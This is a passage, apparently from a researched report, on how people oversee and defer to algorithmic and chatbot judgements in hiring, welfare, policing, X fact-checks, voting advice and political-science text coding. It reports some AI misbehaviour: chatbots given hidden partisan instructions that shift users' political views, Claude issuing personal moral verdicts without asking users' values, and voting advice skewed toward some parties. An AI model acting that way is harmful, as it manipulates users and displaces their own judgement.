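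The applicants were 528 real people who had already done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money, so their choices had a measurable right answer, at least from the employer's or lender's point of view.

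Some professionals worked alone and others saw grades from one of two AI models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality to predict performance, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out both. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Participants | Gender | Nationality |
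|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, despite the warning, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. They underused the AI as a guide to performance, yet their choices still reflected some of its discrimination, because a model that changes only a few choices in every hundred can reverse a small preference across thousands of decisions.

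The study's design gave participants a reason not to correct the discrimination. The generic hiring model was 91 per cent accurate and the fair one 85 per cent, though these figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. Participants were paid for picking strong performers but not for treating groups equally. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness when the two conflicted. Some participants may have noticed the discrimination and considered it acceptable, which is a different problem from not noticing it.

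Gaudeul and colleagues found little evidence in the experiment that AI advice strengthens people's prejudices. They asked participants beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced participants' choices to the same extent whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Human review did not remove the model's biases from the result, and it added those of the reviewers.

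### Workload, blame and missing information

Laboratory studies of overreliance mostly look for its causes in how people think. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, instead finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology shape how closely staff oversee an algorithm. These conditions can lead even officials who are sceptical of the scores to accept them.

Fear of blame can lead to overreliance without automation bias. Suppose a clerk expects ten times as much trouble for changing a correct profile as for leaving a wrong one in place. If *p* is the probability that the profile is wrong, the expected blame is *p* for accepting it and 10(1 − *p*) for changing it. Changing the profile brings less blame only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, so a clerk who is 80 per cent sure that the software is wrong will accept its answer. Training about automation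 bias would not help, because the clerk has already thought about the case and disagrees with the software.

Officers also risk more blame for lowering a woman's risk score than for raising it. An officer who lowers it will look negligent if her partner attacks her, while raising it unnecessarily mostly wastes police time. Police in the Basque Country use a separate risk tool, and officers there may raise its score but never lower it. One of them told AlgorithmWatch, in *Basque Country*, that they normally raise it. This rule prevents officers from dismissing a risk that the software has found, but it also stops them from correcting scores that are too high, which take protection away from other women if resources are limited.

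Workload has a more obvious effect, since someone with four minutes per person can't look for facts that the form leaves out. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare (2023)* describes caseworkers, already short of time and resources, who had to do extra work to repair problems that algorithms caused. Better software may not solve this, because reviewers who expect few errors have less reason to look for them. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI made less effort and assessed candidates less accurately than those with the worse one.

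Officials also need information that the software lacks, and a way to learn when it fails. The Polish ministry kept its formula secret, so clerks could not see which answer had put someone in profile III. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and wanted more guidance on when to override it. But feedback may not be enough. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after the algorithm was explained to them and they had used it for several rounds.

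### When officials' changes help and when they do harm

The best evidence that officials can catch a system's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with the correct scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

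This setting was favourable for review because the staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case. Polish clerks had only a few minutes and mostly the same facts as the software. The fault also produced scores that were wrong by the system's own standard, and such errors are easier to notice than a correctly calculated score that rests on a bad definition of risk.

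A later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, covered four years of decisions. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. Interviews suggested that staff considered each family's wider situation and made allowances for the algorithm's limitations. Their discretion made the outcome more equal, though the smaller gap does not prove that their individual decisions were more accurate.

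Discretion has had the opposite effect in American criminal courts. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics (2022)* cites research by Alex Albright in which judges' uneven use of risk scores widened the gap in detention between Black and white defendants. It also cites research by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues that found a similar effect between richer and poorer defendants. In such cases, two people may receive the same score, but the judge makes an exception for only one of them.

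Overrides can also make decisions less accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examines bail decisions. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic recent events.

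A Spanish case shows the danger of overriding a risk score without new information. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, and asked for a protection order. VioGén rated her risk as low. The officers made no further inquiries and lowered the rating to "no apreciado". In September 2020 a national court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her adequately. Statistics would count this change as human judgement prevailing over the software.

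Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues from the wider research that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies expect. The Allegheny and bail studies suggest a narrower conclusion, that review helps when officials have relevant information the system lacks and are free to act on it. Researchers could identify the better judges because they could check the outcomes of bail decisions, such as whether a released defendant committed another offence. Polish job centres could have checked whether people found work, but that would not have shown who deserved help, which the profiles determined.

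## Citizens who ask chatbots for political verdicts

When a citizen asks a chatbot whether a politician's claim is true or which party to vote for, the citizen is the only reviewer of the answer. Job centres and police forces at least assign someone to review a computer's output.

The answer can influence that person in two ways. They may be persuaded, which means they weigh the chatbot's evidence or argument and find it convincing, or they may defer, adopting the verdict without weighing the reasons for it, as in Shaw and Nave's cognitive surrender. Someone persuaded by a bad argument can still drop the view when the argument fails, while someone who deferred has no basis for the view except the chatbot's reliability. The two are hard to distinguish because most studies record only what people asked or whether their answers changed.

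### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On the social media platform X, users can reply to a post and tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers in public. Many ask "is this true?" *@Grok Is This True?*, a study by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, examined such requests in English to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that the study's latest version counts 1,555,275 requests. Their own 10 per cent sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 contained 47,899, which implies about 480,000 over the two months for the few phrases they searched for. War and politics were the largest topics, each with about 15 per cent of the questioned posts, although a keyword classifier could not assign a topic to 41 per cent of the posts.

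People tag Grok to argue as well as to find things out. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues classified 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025. Users wanted fact-checks in 21.7 per cent of them, wanted support for their own argument in 18.9 per cent, and argued with Grok in 13.5 per cent (the categories overlap). One user got Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together" and then asked how it applied to people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book.

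*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) concludes from about 1.1 million posts that users treat Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" of political disputes. In one exchange, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was best on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". But a question doesn't show what the person did with the answer. They may have already reached a verdict and want Grok's backing in an argument, or they may argue with Grok rather than defer to it. Few other people see a typical reply, since *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that the median reply in spring 2025 had 44 views.

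It is also hard to say how often Grok is right. In the latest version of Renault's study, as Wack and Warren report it, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. Since even professionals often disagree about such posts, some of Grok's apparent errors are probably disputes over what counts as "true" or "misleading".

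Wack and Warren used Perplexity as a second opinion on Grok's verdicts. When Perplexity could resolve a claim, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. In an earlier version of Renault's study, the two chatbots agreed on 52.6 per cent of posts and directly contradicted each other on 13.6 per cent. Wack and Warren's figures are higher at least partly because they exclude Grok's mixed verdicts and the claims that Perplexity could not resolve. Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, since both may rely on the same mistaken reports.

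Chatbots have had particular difficulty with breaking news. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users tagged Grok 353 times under an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. People who asked the same question moments apart could therefore come away with opposite beliefs. Before X displayed a correction written by its users, 31 per cent of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

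Chatbots have since done better on a different test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, and found that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". However, some of those stories had circulated for months, so the chatbots had more reporting to draw on than they would for a new video.

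Only 30.4 per cent of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent gave no evidence. Most users therefore saw little evidence that could persuade them, and would have had to repeat the research themselves to check the verdict.

None of these studies of posts on X measured whether people believed Grok, but Renault and colleagues tested this in a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by the chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants' reactions divided along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. On X, too, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true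 of Perplexity.

The experiment measured changes in belief, which could come from persuasion or deference. The partisan split suggests that some participants were judging the source as well as the argument. Judging the source can be sensible if they know how reliable it is, but party loyalty is a poor guide to accuracy. If people choose a chatbot because it seems to be on their side, they may check it least when it confirms what they already think.

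### Asking which party to vote for

A week before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. It had compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online guides that match voters to parties through a questionnaire. Particle News' *Dutch regulator warns voters off AI chatbots* names the four as ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and says the authority gave them simulated voter profiles based on the positions of Dutch parties.

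Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 per cent of cases, and in over 80 per cent for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30 per cent and the alliance's at 25 per cent. Four other parties, among them D66 and the VVD, barely appeared, and another four, including the centre-right CDA, were almost entirely absent.

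Whether 56 per cent is too high depends on how many of the profiles matched the two parties. If the profiles had been split equally among the 15 parties in parliament, a perfect adviser would have named these two in 2 of 15 cases, or about 13 per cent. Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* compares the figure with polls that gave the two parties just over a third of the vote, which is the wrong comparison because the profiles represented party positions, not a sample of voters.

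The two voting guides also depend on debatable choices, so differences between their results and the chatbots' do not prove that the chatbots are wrong. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on Smartvote, a Swiss guide, in which small changes to the questions, the weights or the measure of similarity substantially changed the recommendations. Suppose a voter differs from party A by 3 points on one issue and agrees with it on another, and differs from party B by 2 points on both. Two reasonable methods then give different matches. Adding the differences gives 3 for A and 4 for B, so A is the better match. Adding their squares gives 9 for A and 8 for B, so B is the better match.

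The strongest evidence against the chatbots is that they almost never recommended the CDA, even to profiles that exactly matched its positions, which is a mistake by any measure of similarity. Voters would also find this mistake hard to notice, because they can look up the programme of a party that a chatbot recommends but have little reason to look up one that it never mentions. Missing a party in this way resembles the errors of omission that Skitka observed in her flight simulations.

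A later test in Germany had better results. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents. Following its advice would have brought most of them closer to a party that shared their views. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula did, which adds up a voter's distance from each party on the issues, weighted by how much the voter cares about each one. Gemini hardly ever recommended two left-wing parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

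These findings are compatible, because advice can help most individuals and still distort an election. If voters make unrelated mistakes, many cancel out across the electorate, but a chatbot that favours the same parties for everyone pushes its users' votes in the same direction. Atkinson and Saproza add that the causes of such biases are extremely difficult to trace, whereas anyone who knows a voting guide's formula can work out why it named a party.

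Both tests measured how good the advice was. Neither had voters read the advice and then make a choice, so the tests didn't measure whether it persuaded people or whether people deferred to it.

### Talking to a chatbot with a political bias

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recorded people's views before and after a conversation. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, and randomly gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Hidden instructions created the bias. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it might be biased.

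In the opinion task, participants rated their support for two obscure policies, asked the chatbot about them, and rated them again. Conservatives usually favor one of the policies (for example, covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder), and liberals usually favor the other. Compared with Democrats who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the conservative one had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift on the conservative policy and about 4.2 times the odds on the liberal policy. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot also became less supportive of the conservative policy than those who used the neutral one.

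The liberal version did not increase support for the liberal policies more than the neutral version did, apparently because the neutral version itself moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. Even a chatbot without partisan instructions can therefore change opinions, which makes it an imperfect baseline.

In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four public services. They proposed a budget, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and made a final decision. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose chatbot opposed their party.

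| Service | Democrats, conservative chatbot | Republicans, liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last are too large to attribute to chance. They are substantial for conversations that averaged five exchanges, although people may change their minds more easily about an imaginary city's budget than about a real vote. Fisher and colleagues also instructed the chatbots to be partisan, so the experiment shows how much deliberate bias can influence people, not how much an ordinary assistant does. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, and GPT-3.5 is now long out of date.

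The experiment measured how much the chatbot influenced participants, but not whether it persuaded them or they deferred to it. The versions of the chatbot used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations. The conservative version, for example, stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices. Someone who gave veterans more money after reading this may have found the argument convincing. But 48 per cent of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget, and some of them may have adopted it without weighing the reasons. Researchers could test this by showing one group only a recommended budget and another group the same budget with reasons. If both groups changed their own budgets equally, the reasons probably made little difference.

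Recognising the bias did not seem to protect people. About 54 per cent of those with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not. Fisher and colleagues caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were somewhat less affected, though this appeared mainly in one comparison, among Democrats discussing conservative policies. Fisher and colleagues suggest AI education as a remedy. The evidence for this is thin because participants rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly may differ from the rest in other ways. In the Aalto University experiment, people who knew more about AI were more overconfident.

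### Handing over value judgements

Some people ask a chatbot to decide what is right or who is to blame. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The value-judgement category covers people who delegate moral decisions to the chatbot. In some conversations, Claude declared someone "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the user.

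The most common type of severe case, which concerned beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, so severe delegation of value judgements was even rarer. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. The study therefore provides more evidence about private moral verdicts than about political ones.

To protect users' privacy, a model rather than a person classified the conversations. When cases are this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 750 of the 1.5 million conversations are real cases, and that the model finds all of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 2,250 conversations, two-thirds of them by mistake. The model could also miss real cases, which would make the problem look smaller than it is.

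The category is open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues call a value judgement distorted when it is not true to the person's own values, but a single conversation may not reveal those values. They therefore mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. They also note that deference is not always a problem, since people can have good reasons to follow someone else's guidance.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on such ratings may reward chatbots for taking decisions away from people, but also that people may have a lasting wish to defer to chatbots. A rating can't capture later regret, such as that of some users who sent messages Claude wrote for them and then came back and said "it wasn't me".

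This study comes closest of them all to measuring deference, because it looked for people who ask a chatbot to make the judgement for them. But people who ask for a verdict may not accept it, and the transcripts only sometimes show what they did next.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October 2026 version of the Spec lists human agency among its five main values, and treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values. These principles can conflict when someone writes "just tell me who to vote for", because the instruction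 is clear but following it replaces the person's judgement with the model's.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinions. xAI's standing instructions for Grok 4, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), covered users who tried to force a particular format or a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Grok could ignore those restrictions and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". It could therefore have rejected the yes-or-no format that Justin Fox imposed on ChatGPT when he sorted the humanities grants. But the two sides of a contested question may not agree on which viewpoint is non-partisan.

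Models may also respond differently to different people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had simulated users with stated political identities discuss abortion with Grok over three turns. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a stance with strongly liberal users in 4 per cent of its first replies and 56 per cent of its third replies. It never took one with undecided users. Grok 4.3, tested in July, took a stance in 29 per cent of its replies to strongly liberal users and 7 per cent of those to undecided users. These figures are rough because they cover a single issue, with only 50 conversations per group for each model. But they suggest that whether a person gets a political verdict can depend on their stated identity and the length of the conversation.

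The Dutch authority wanted developers to stop their chatbots from giving any voting advice. That would keep voters from following bad recommendations, but if Atkinson and Saproza are right, it would also deprive many voters of useful help. A chatbot could instead set out where every party stands on the issues a voter cares about, with links to the party programmes, and leave the choice to the voter. It could still describe a party unfairly, but the voter would see every party's position and could check the chatbot's account against the programmes.

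## Political scientists who code texts with models, and how human samples correct them

Political scientists often want to know how common something is, such as hate speech in a million posts or protests in decades of news reports, when there are too many texts to read. They call labelling each text "coding". For years they paid students or online workers to code a few thousand texts, and sometimes trained a classifier on the results. Many now give a language model a codebook and have it code the whole collection.

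When political scientists use a model to code texts, an occasional wrong label does little harm, because nobody loses a grant or police protection over it. Errors that tend in one direction do more harm, because they distort the totals and comparisons that researchers publish. Researchers can estimate this bias by coding a small random sample of the texts themselves, then subtract it from the model's result.

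### Early results in the models' favour

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave GPT-3.5 the same codebooks they had written for their research assistants. The model labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation, in tasks such as identifying a text's topic or its stance on a law. On average, it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

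That study measured accuracy as agreement with trained political science students, using only texts on which two students had agreed. The model therefore matched the students' labels on fairly clear texts more often than the crowd workers did, but the study could not show that the model classified those texts better than the students. Two runs of the model agreed at least 91 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for two students. This is weak evidence of quality, because running one model twice is more like asking the same coder twice than asking two coders.

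Törnberg (2024) avoided human reference labels in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* by choosing a question with a known answer. GPT-4 classified politicians into one of two parties, each from a single tweet. On 500 American tweets it was right 93.4 per cent of the time. Three experts with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83.0 per cent, and their majority vote was right 86.0 per cent of the time. Two of the three experts and eight of ten crowd workers thought a Democrat had written a tweet praising Down Syndrome Awareness Month. GPT-4 correctly labelled it Republican, with the explanation that Republicans sometimes connect the subject with their opposition to abortion.

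Even GPT-4, a model from 2023, could pick up implicit political meaning that specialists missed. But its answers about a politician's party could be checked against a public record, and no such record exists for whether a tweet is populist or hateful. A high score at identifying party therefore does not guarantee good labels for populism or hate.

### Comparing models with people who disagree

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models with people without assuming that the people were right. They took one category, such as "negative campaigning" or "moral rhetoric", from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded the texts without discussing them, and thirteen models coded the same texts using the same codebooks.

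They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when coders always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The table leaves out Mistral 7B, an older and weaker model that did worse than the others.

| Studies | Agreement between people | Agreement between a model and people |
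|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. In the first group of studies, models agreed with one person about 89 per cent of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66 per cent when those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and coding rules, and that researchers should not automatically count a model's label as an error when it differs from a human's.

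They tested this by rewriting one codebook, which covered statements about an adversary's domestic politics, to include clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. The 165 crowd workers who coded some of the texts agreed with the researchers much less than the models did, as in Gilardi's study.

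The human benchmark was low, though. The three coders had no training or practice round, and their agreement on "emotive rhetoric" was slightly worse than chance. Matching coders who agree so little is not evidence that a model can identify the category. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more.

Equal agreement can also hide a bias. Suppose two people each mark 30 of 100 posts as hateful and disagree on 20, because each has marked 10 that the other has not. A model marks all 40 posts that either person marked, plus 10 more. It disagrees with each person on 20 posts, so every pair agrees 80 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is even slightly higher between the model and either person (about 0.59) than between the two people (about 0.53). But the model marks 50 posts as hateful and each person marks only 30, so they are far from equivalent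 for a researcher who wants to know how common hate speech is.

### Uneven results across tasks and prompts

A model can code one category well and another badly. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, had GPT-4 repeat 27 coding tasks from 11 published studies. The data were in password-protected archives or came directly from the researchers, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Its median accuracy was 0.85 and its median F1 score was 0.71, but the F1 scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. On nine tasks, either it missed more than half of the cases people had identified or more than half of the cases it flagged were wrong. On two tasks that used the same political speeches, it scored 0.26 and 0.81.

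GPT-4 also tended to mark more texts than the human coders did, with recall higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of texts a model marks to texts in the reference labels, so a model with the median recall of 0.83 and the median precision of 0.65 would report about 28 per cent too many cases.

Pangakis and Wolken treated the published human labels as correct, so some of these apparent errors may reflect the ambiguity that Nakamura and colleagues describe. Newer models would probably do better. Still, a researcher could not have used the good results on some tasks to predict which others would go badly.

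Results also depend on small choices in the set-up. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four political coding tasks, and a different model did best on each. One task was to judge whether speeches in the European Parliament presented the effects of climate change as near or distant. Telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its F1 score on this task from 0.57 to 0.23, while telling it to reason step by step raised the score to 0.64. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some models but made the two strongest slightly worse on average.

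Larger models may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Törnberg found that GPT-4's answers barely changed when the instructions did, and McLaren's team used compressed models from 2025 or earlier. But since no prompt style was reliably better, a researcher has to test the exact combination of model, prompt and category rather than rely on advice from another project.

### What counts as a protest

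Some errors happen because nobody has defined the category. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, imagine a political scientist studying whether protests turn voters against a government. The theory is that large, peaceful protests make opposition seem less risky. People hired to code news articles for the study will soon ask whether strikes count, how many people must take part, and whether violence by the protesters rules an event out. The researcher has to answer these questions and put the answers in the codebook.

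A model given the prompt "Classify as protest: yes/no" returns a label for each article. To do so, it must apply some definition of protest, but the researcher hasn't chosen that definition and may never find out what it is. Halterman and Keith call this "silent failure", and Justin Fox risked the same problem with his question about "DEI".

Researchers who do define protest define it differently. ACLED, a widely used database of political violence and protest, counts an event as a protest only if it has at least three participants and they are not violent. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, includes riots and hunger strikes. A report of young people smashing shop windows could therefore be a protest under CAMEO but not under ACLED. Neither definition is more accurate, but only ACLED's suits a theory about peaceful protest.

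Human coders don't always ask for clarification either. Crowd workers often follow the instructions they have, and Nakamura and colleagues deliberately didn't settle doubtful cases together. The benefit comes from the exchange between researcher and coder, which researchers can also neglect when the coders are human. A researcher may be able to have a similar exchange with a model by asking it to list cases the definition doesn't settle. Halterman and Keith see some promise in using models to draft codebooks, but warn that nobody knows whether this makes researchers too confident that a codebook is complete.

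An incomplete definition can bias a study's results even if every coder applies it correctly. Suppose 1,000 articles each describe a different district, with 150 reporting peaceful protests and 50 reporting riots. The researcher wants only the peaceful protests but gives the model and the human coders just the word "protest", and they all mark the same 200 articles. The model has an F1 score of 1 against the human labels, yet the estimated share of districts with protests is 20 per cent instead of 15. If peaceful protests raise the opposition's vote by 2 points and riots lower it by 2, the average effect across the 200 districts is 1 point, half the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

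Halterman and Keith found the same problem in simulations. When the codebook failed to exclude violent events, the estimated effect of protest stayed wrong even if the simulated model applied it perfectly. Checking the model against expert labels did not help, because the experts had used the same incomplete codebook.

### Finding faults in a codebook

Reading the texts on which a model and human coders disagree can help researchers find such gaps. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit in which a researcher looks at the categories with the most errors and reads five to ten texts for each common type of error. The model may have failed to follow a clear rule, the codebook may be faulty, or the human label may be doubtful. The existing definition may also leave a question open, in which case researchers would need to decide what the category means.

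Tai and Li tried this on a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, using Llama 3.3. The codebook's definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but under a later note, any body found with bullet wounds counted as an assassination. The model gave that label to many unexplained killings that the human coders had placed under "Other". Tai and Li changed the note to require some sign that the killers had singled out the victim, and stated more clearly when "Other" applies. On 1,045 texts that they had not used to find the fault, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

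The model also did badly on government attacks on civilians, but Tai and Li did not change the codebook in that case. Human coders had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants. A model applying a consistent rule could not match both labels, so the low score was partly due to the reference labels.

Their second codebook concerned politicians who claim credit for the results of European summits. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Some of the rules evidently came from the training and discussions and were never written into the codebook, which is all a model receives.

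Rewriting a codebook to suit a model also has risks. After studying another model, Gemma, Tai and Li made one revision that improved Gemma's score for the targeted category but lowered Llama's overall score. The revision seems to have adapted the wording to one model more than it clarified the concept. As they point out, a higher F1 score means that a model reproduces the human labels better, not that the new definition is right.

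### How accurate labels can give wrong answers

Suppose a researcher compares hate speech in 1,000 posts by supporters of party A and 1,000 by supporters of party B, and the true share is 20 per cent for both. A model finds every hateful post, but it also wrongly marks 150 posts by supporters of party A, who use more slang, and 50 by supporters of party B. It labels 1,800 of the 2,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 90 per cent. Yet it reports hate speech in 35 per cent of posts by party A's supporters and 25 per cent of those by party B's, a 10-point gap that doesn't exist.

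A larger collection would not help, because the model would keep making the same kind of mistake and the false gap would only look more certain. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simulation in which the labels were 90 per cent accurate. The 95 per cent confidence intervals should have contained the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions, but they did so only 40 per cent of the time because the calculation ignored the labelling errors.

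Real studies have the same problem. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to repeat 37 coding tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. For about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, labels from the best models led to a different conclusion from human labels. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one.

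A dishonest researcher could do much worse. Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect, just by choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts. On average, the choice of prompt explained very little of the risk of a wrong conclusion. No wording is reliably better than the others, but a researcher who tries many can usually find one that gives the result they want.

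### Coding a random sample blind

The safeguards that these researchers recommend fit together into one procedure:

1. Define the category in a codebook, try it on some texts, and revise it until people can apply it without further explanation.
2. Choose the model and the prompt using these trial texts, then freeze both.
3. Draw a new random sample from the collection, and have people code it without seeing the model's labels.
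4. Run the frozen prompt on the whole collection, and compare the model's labels with the human ones on the sample.
5. Use the difference to correct the estimate for the whole collection.

The texts in the third step are "held out", meaning that they were not used to write the codebook or the prompt. Pangakis and Wolken used 250 texts to improve their prompts and a separate 1,000 to test them. If a researcher keeps adjusting a prompt until the model does well on a particular set of texts, the model will score better on those texts than on the rest.

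Statisticians have developed several methods for the last step. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the simplest version. To estimate how common a category is, take the model's share for the whole collection and subtract the amount by which the model exceeded the human coders on the sample:

corrected share = model's share of all texts − (model's share of the sample − human share of the sample)

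In a constructed example, a model codes 10,000 posts and marks 30 per cent as hate speech. People then code a random 500 of the posts without seeing the model's labels, with the following result.

| | Human: hate speech | Human: not hate speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: hate speech | 105 | 50 | 155 |
| Model: not hate speech | 10 | 335 | 345 |
| Total | 115 | 385 | 500 |

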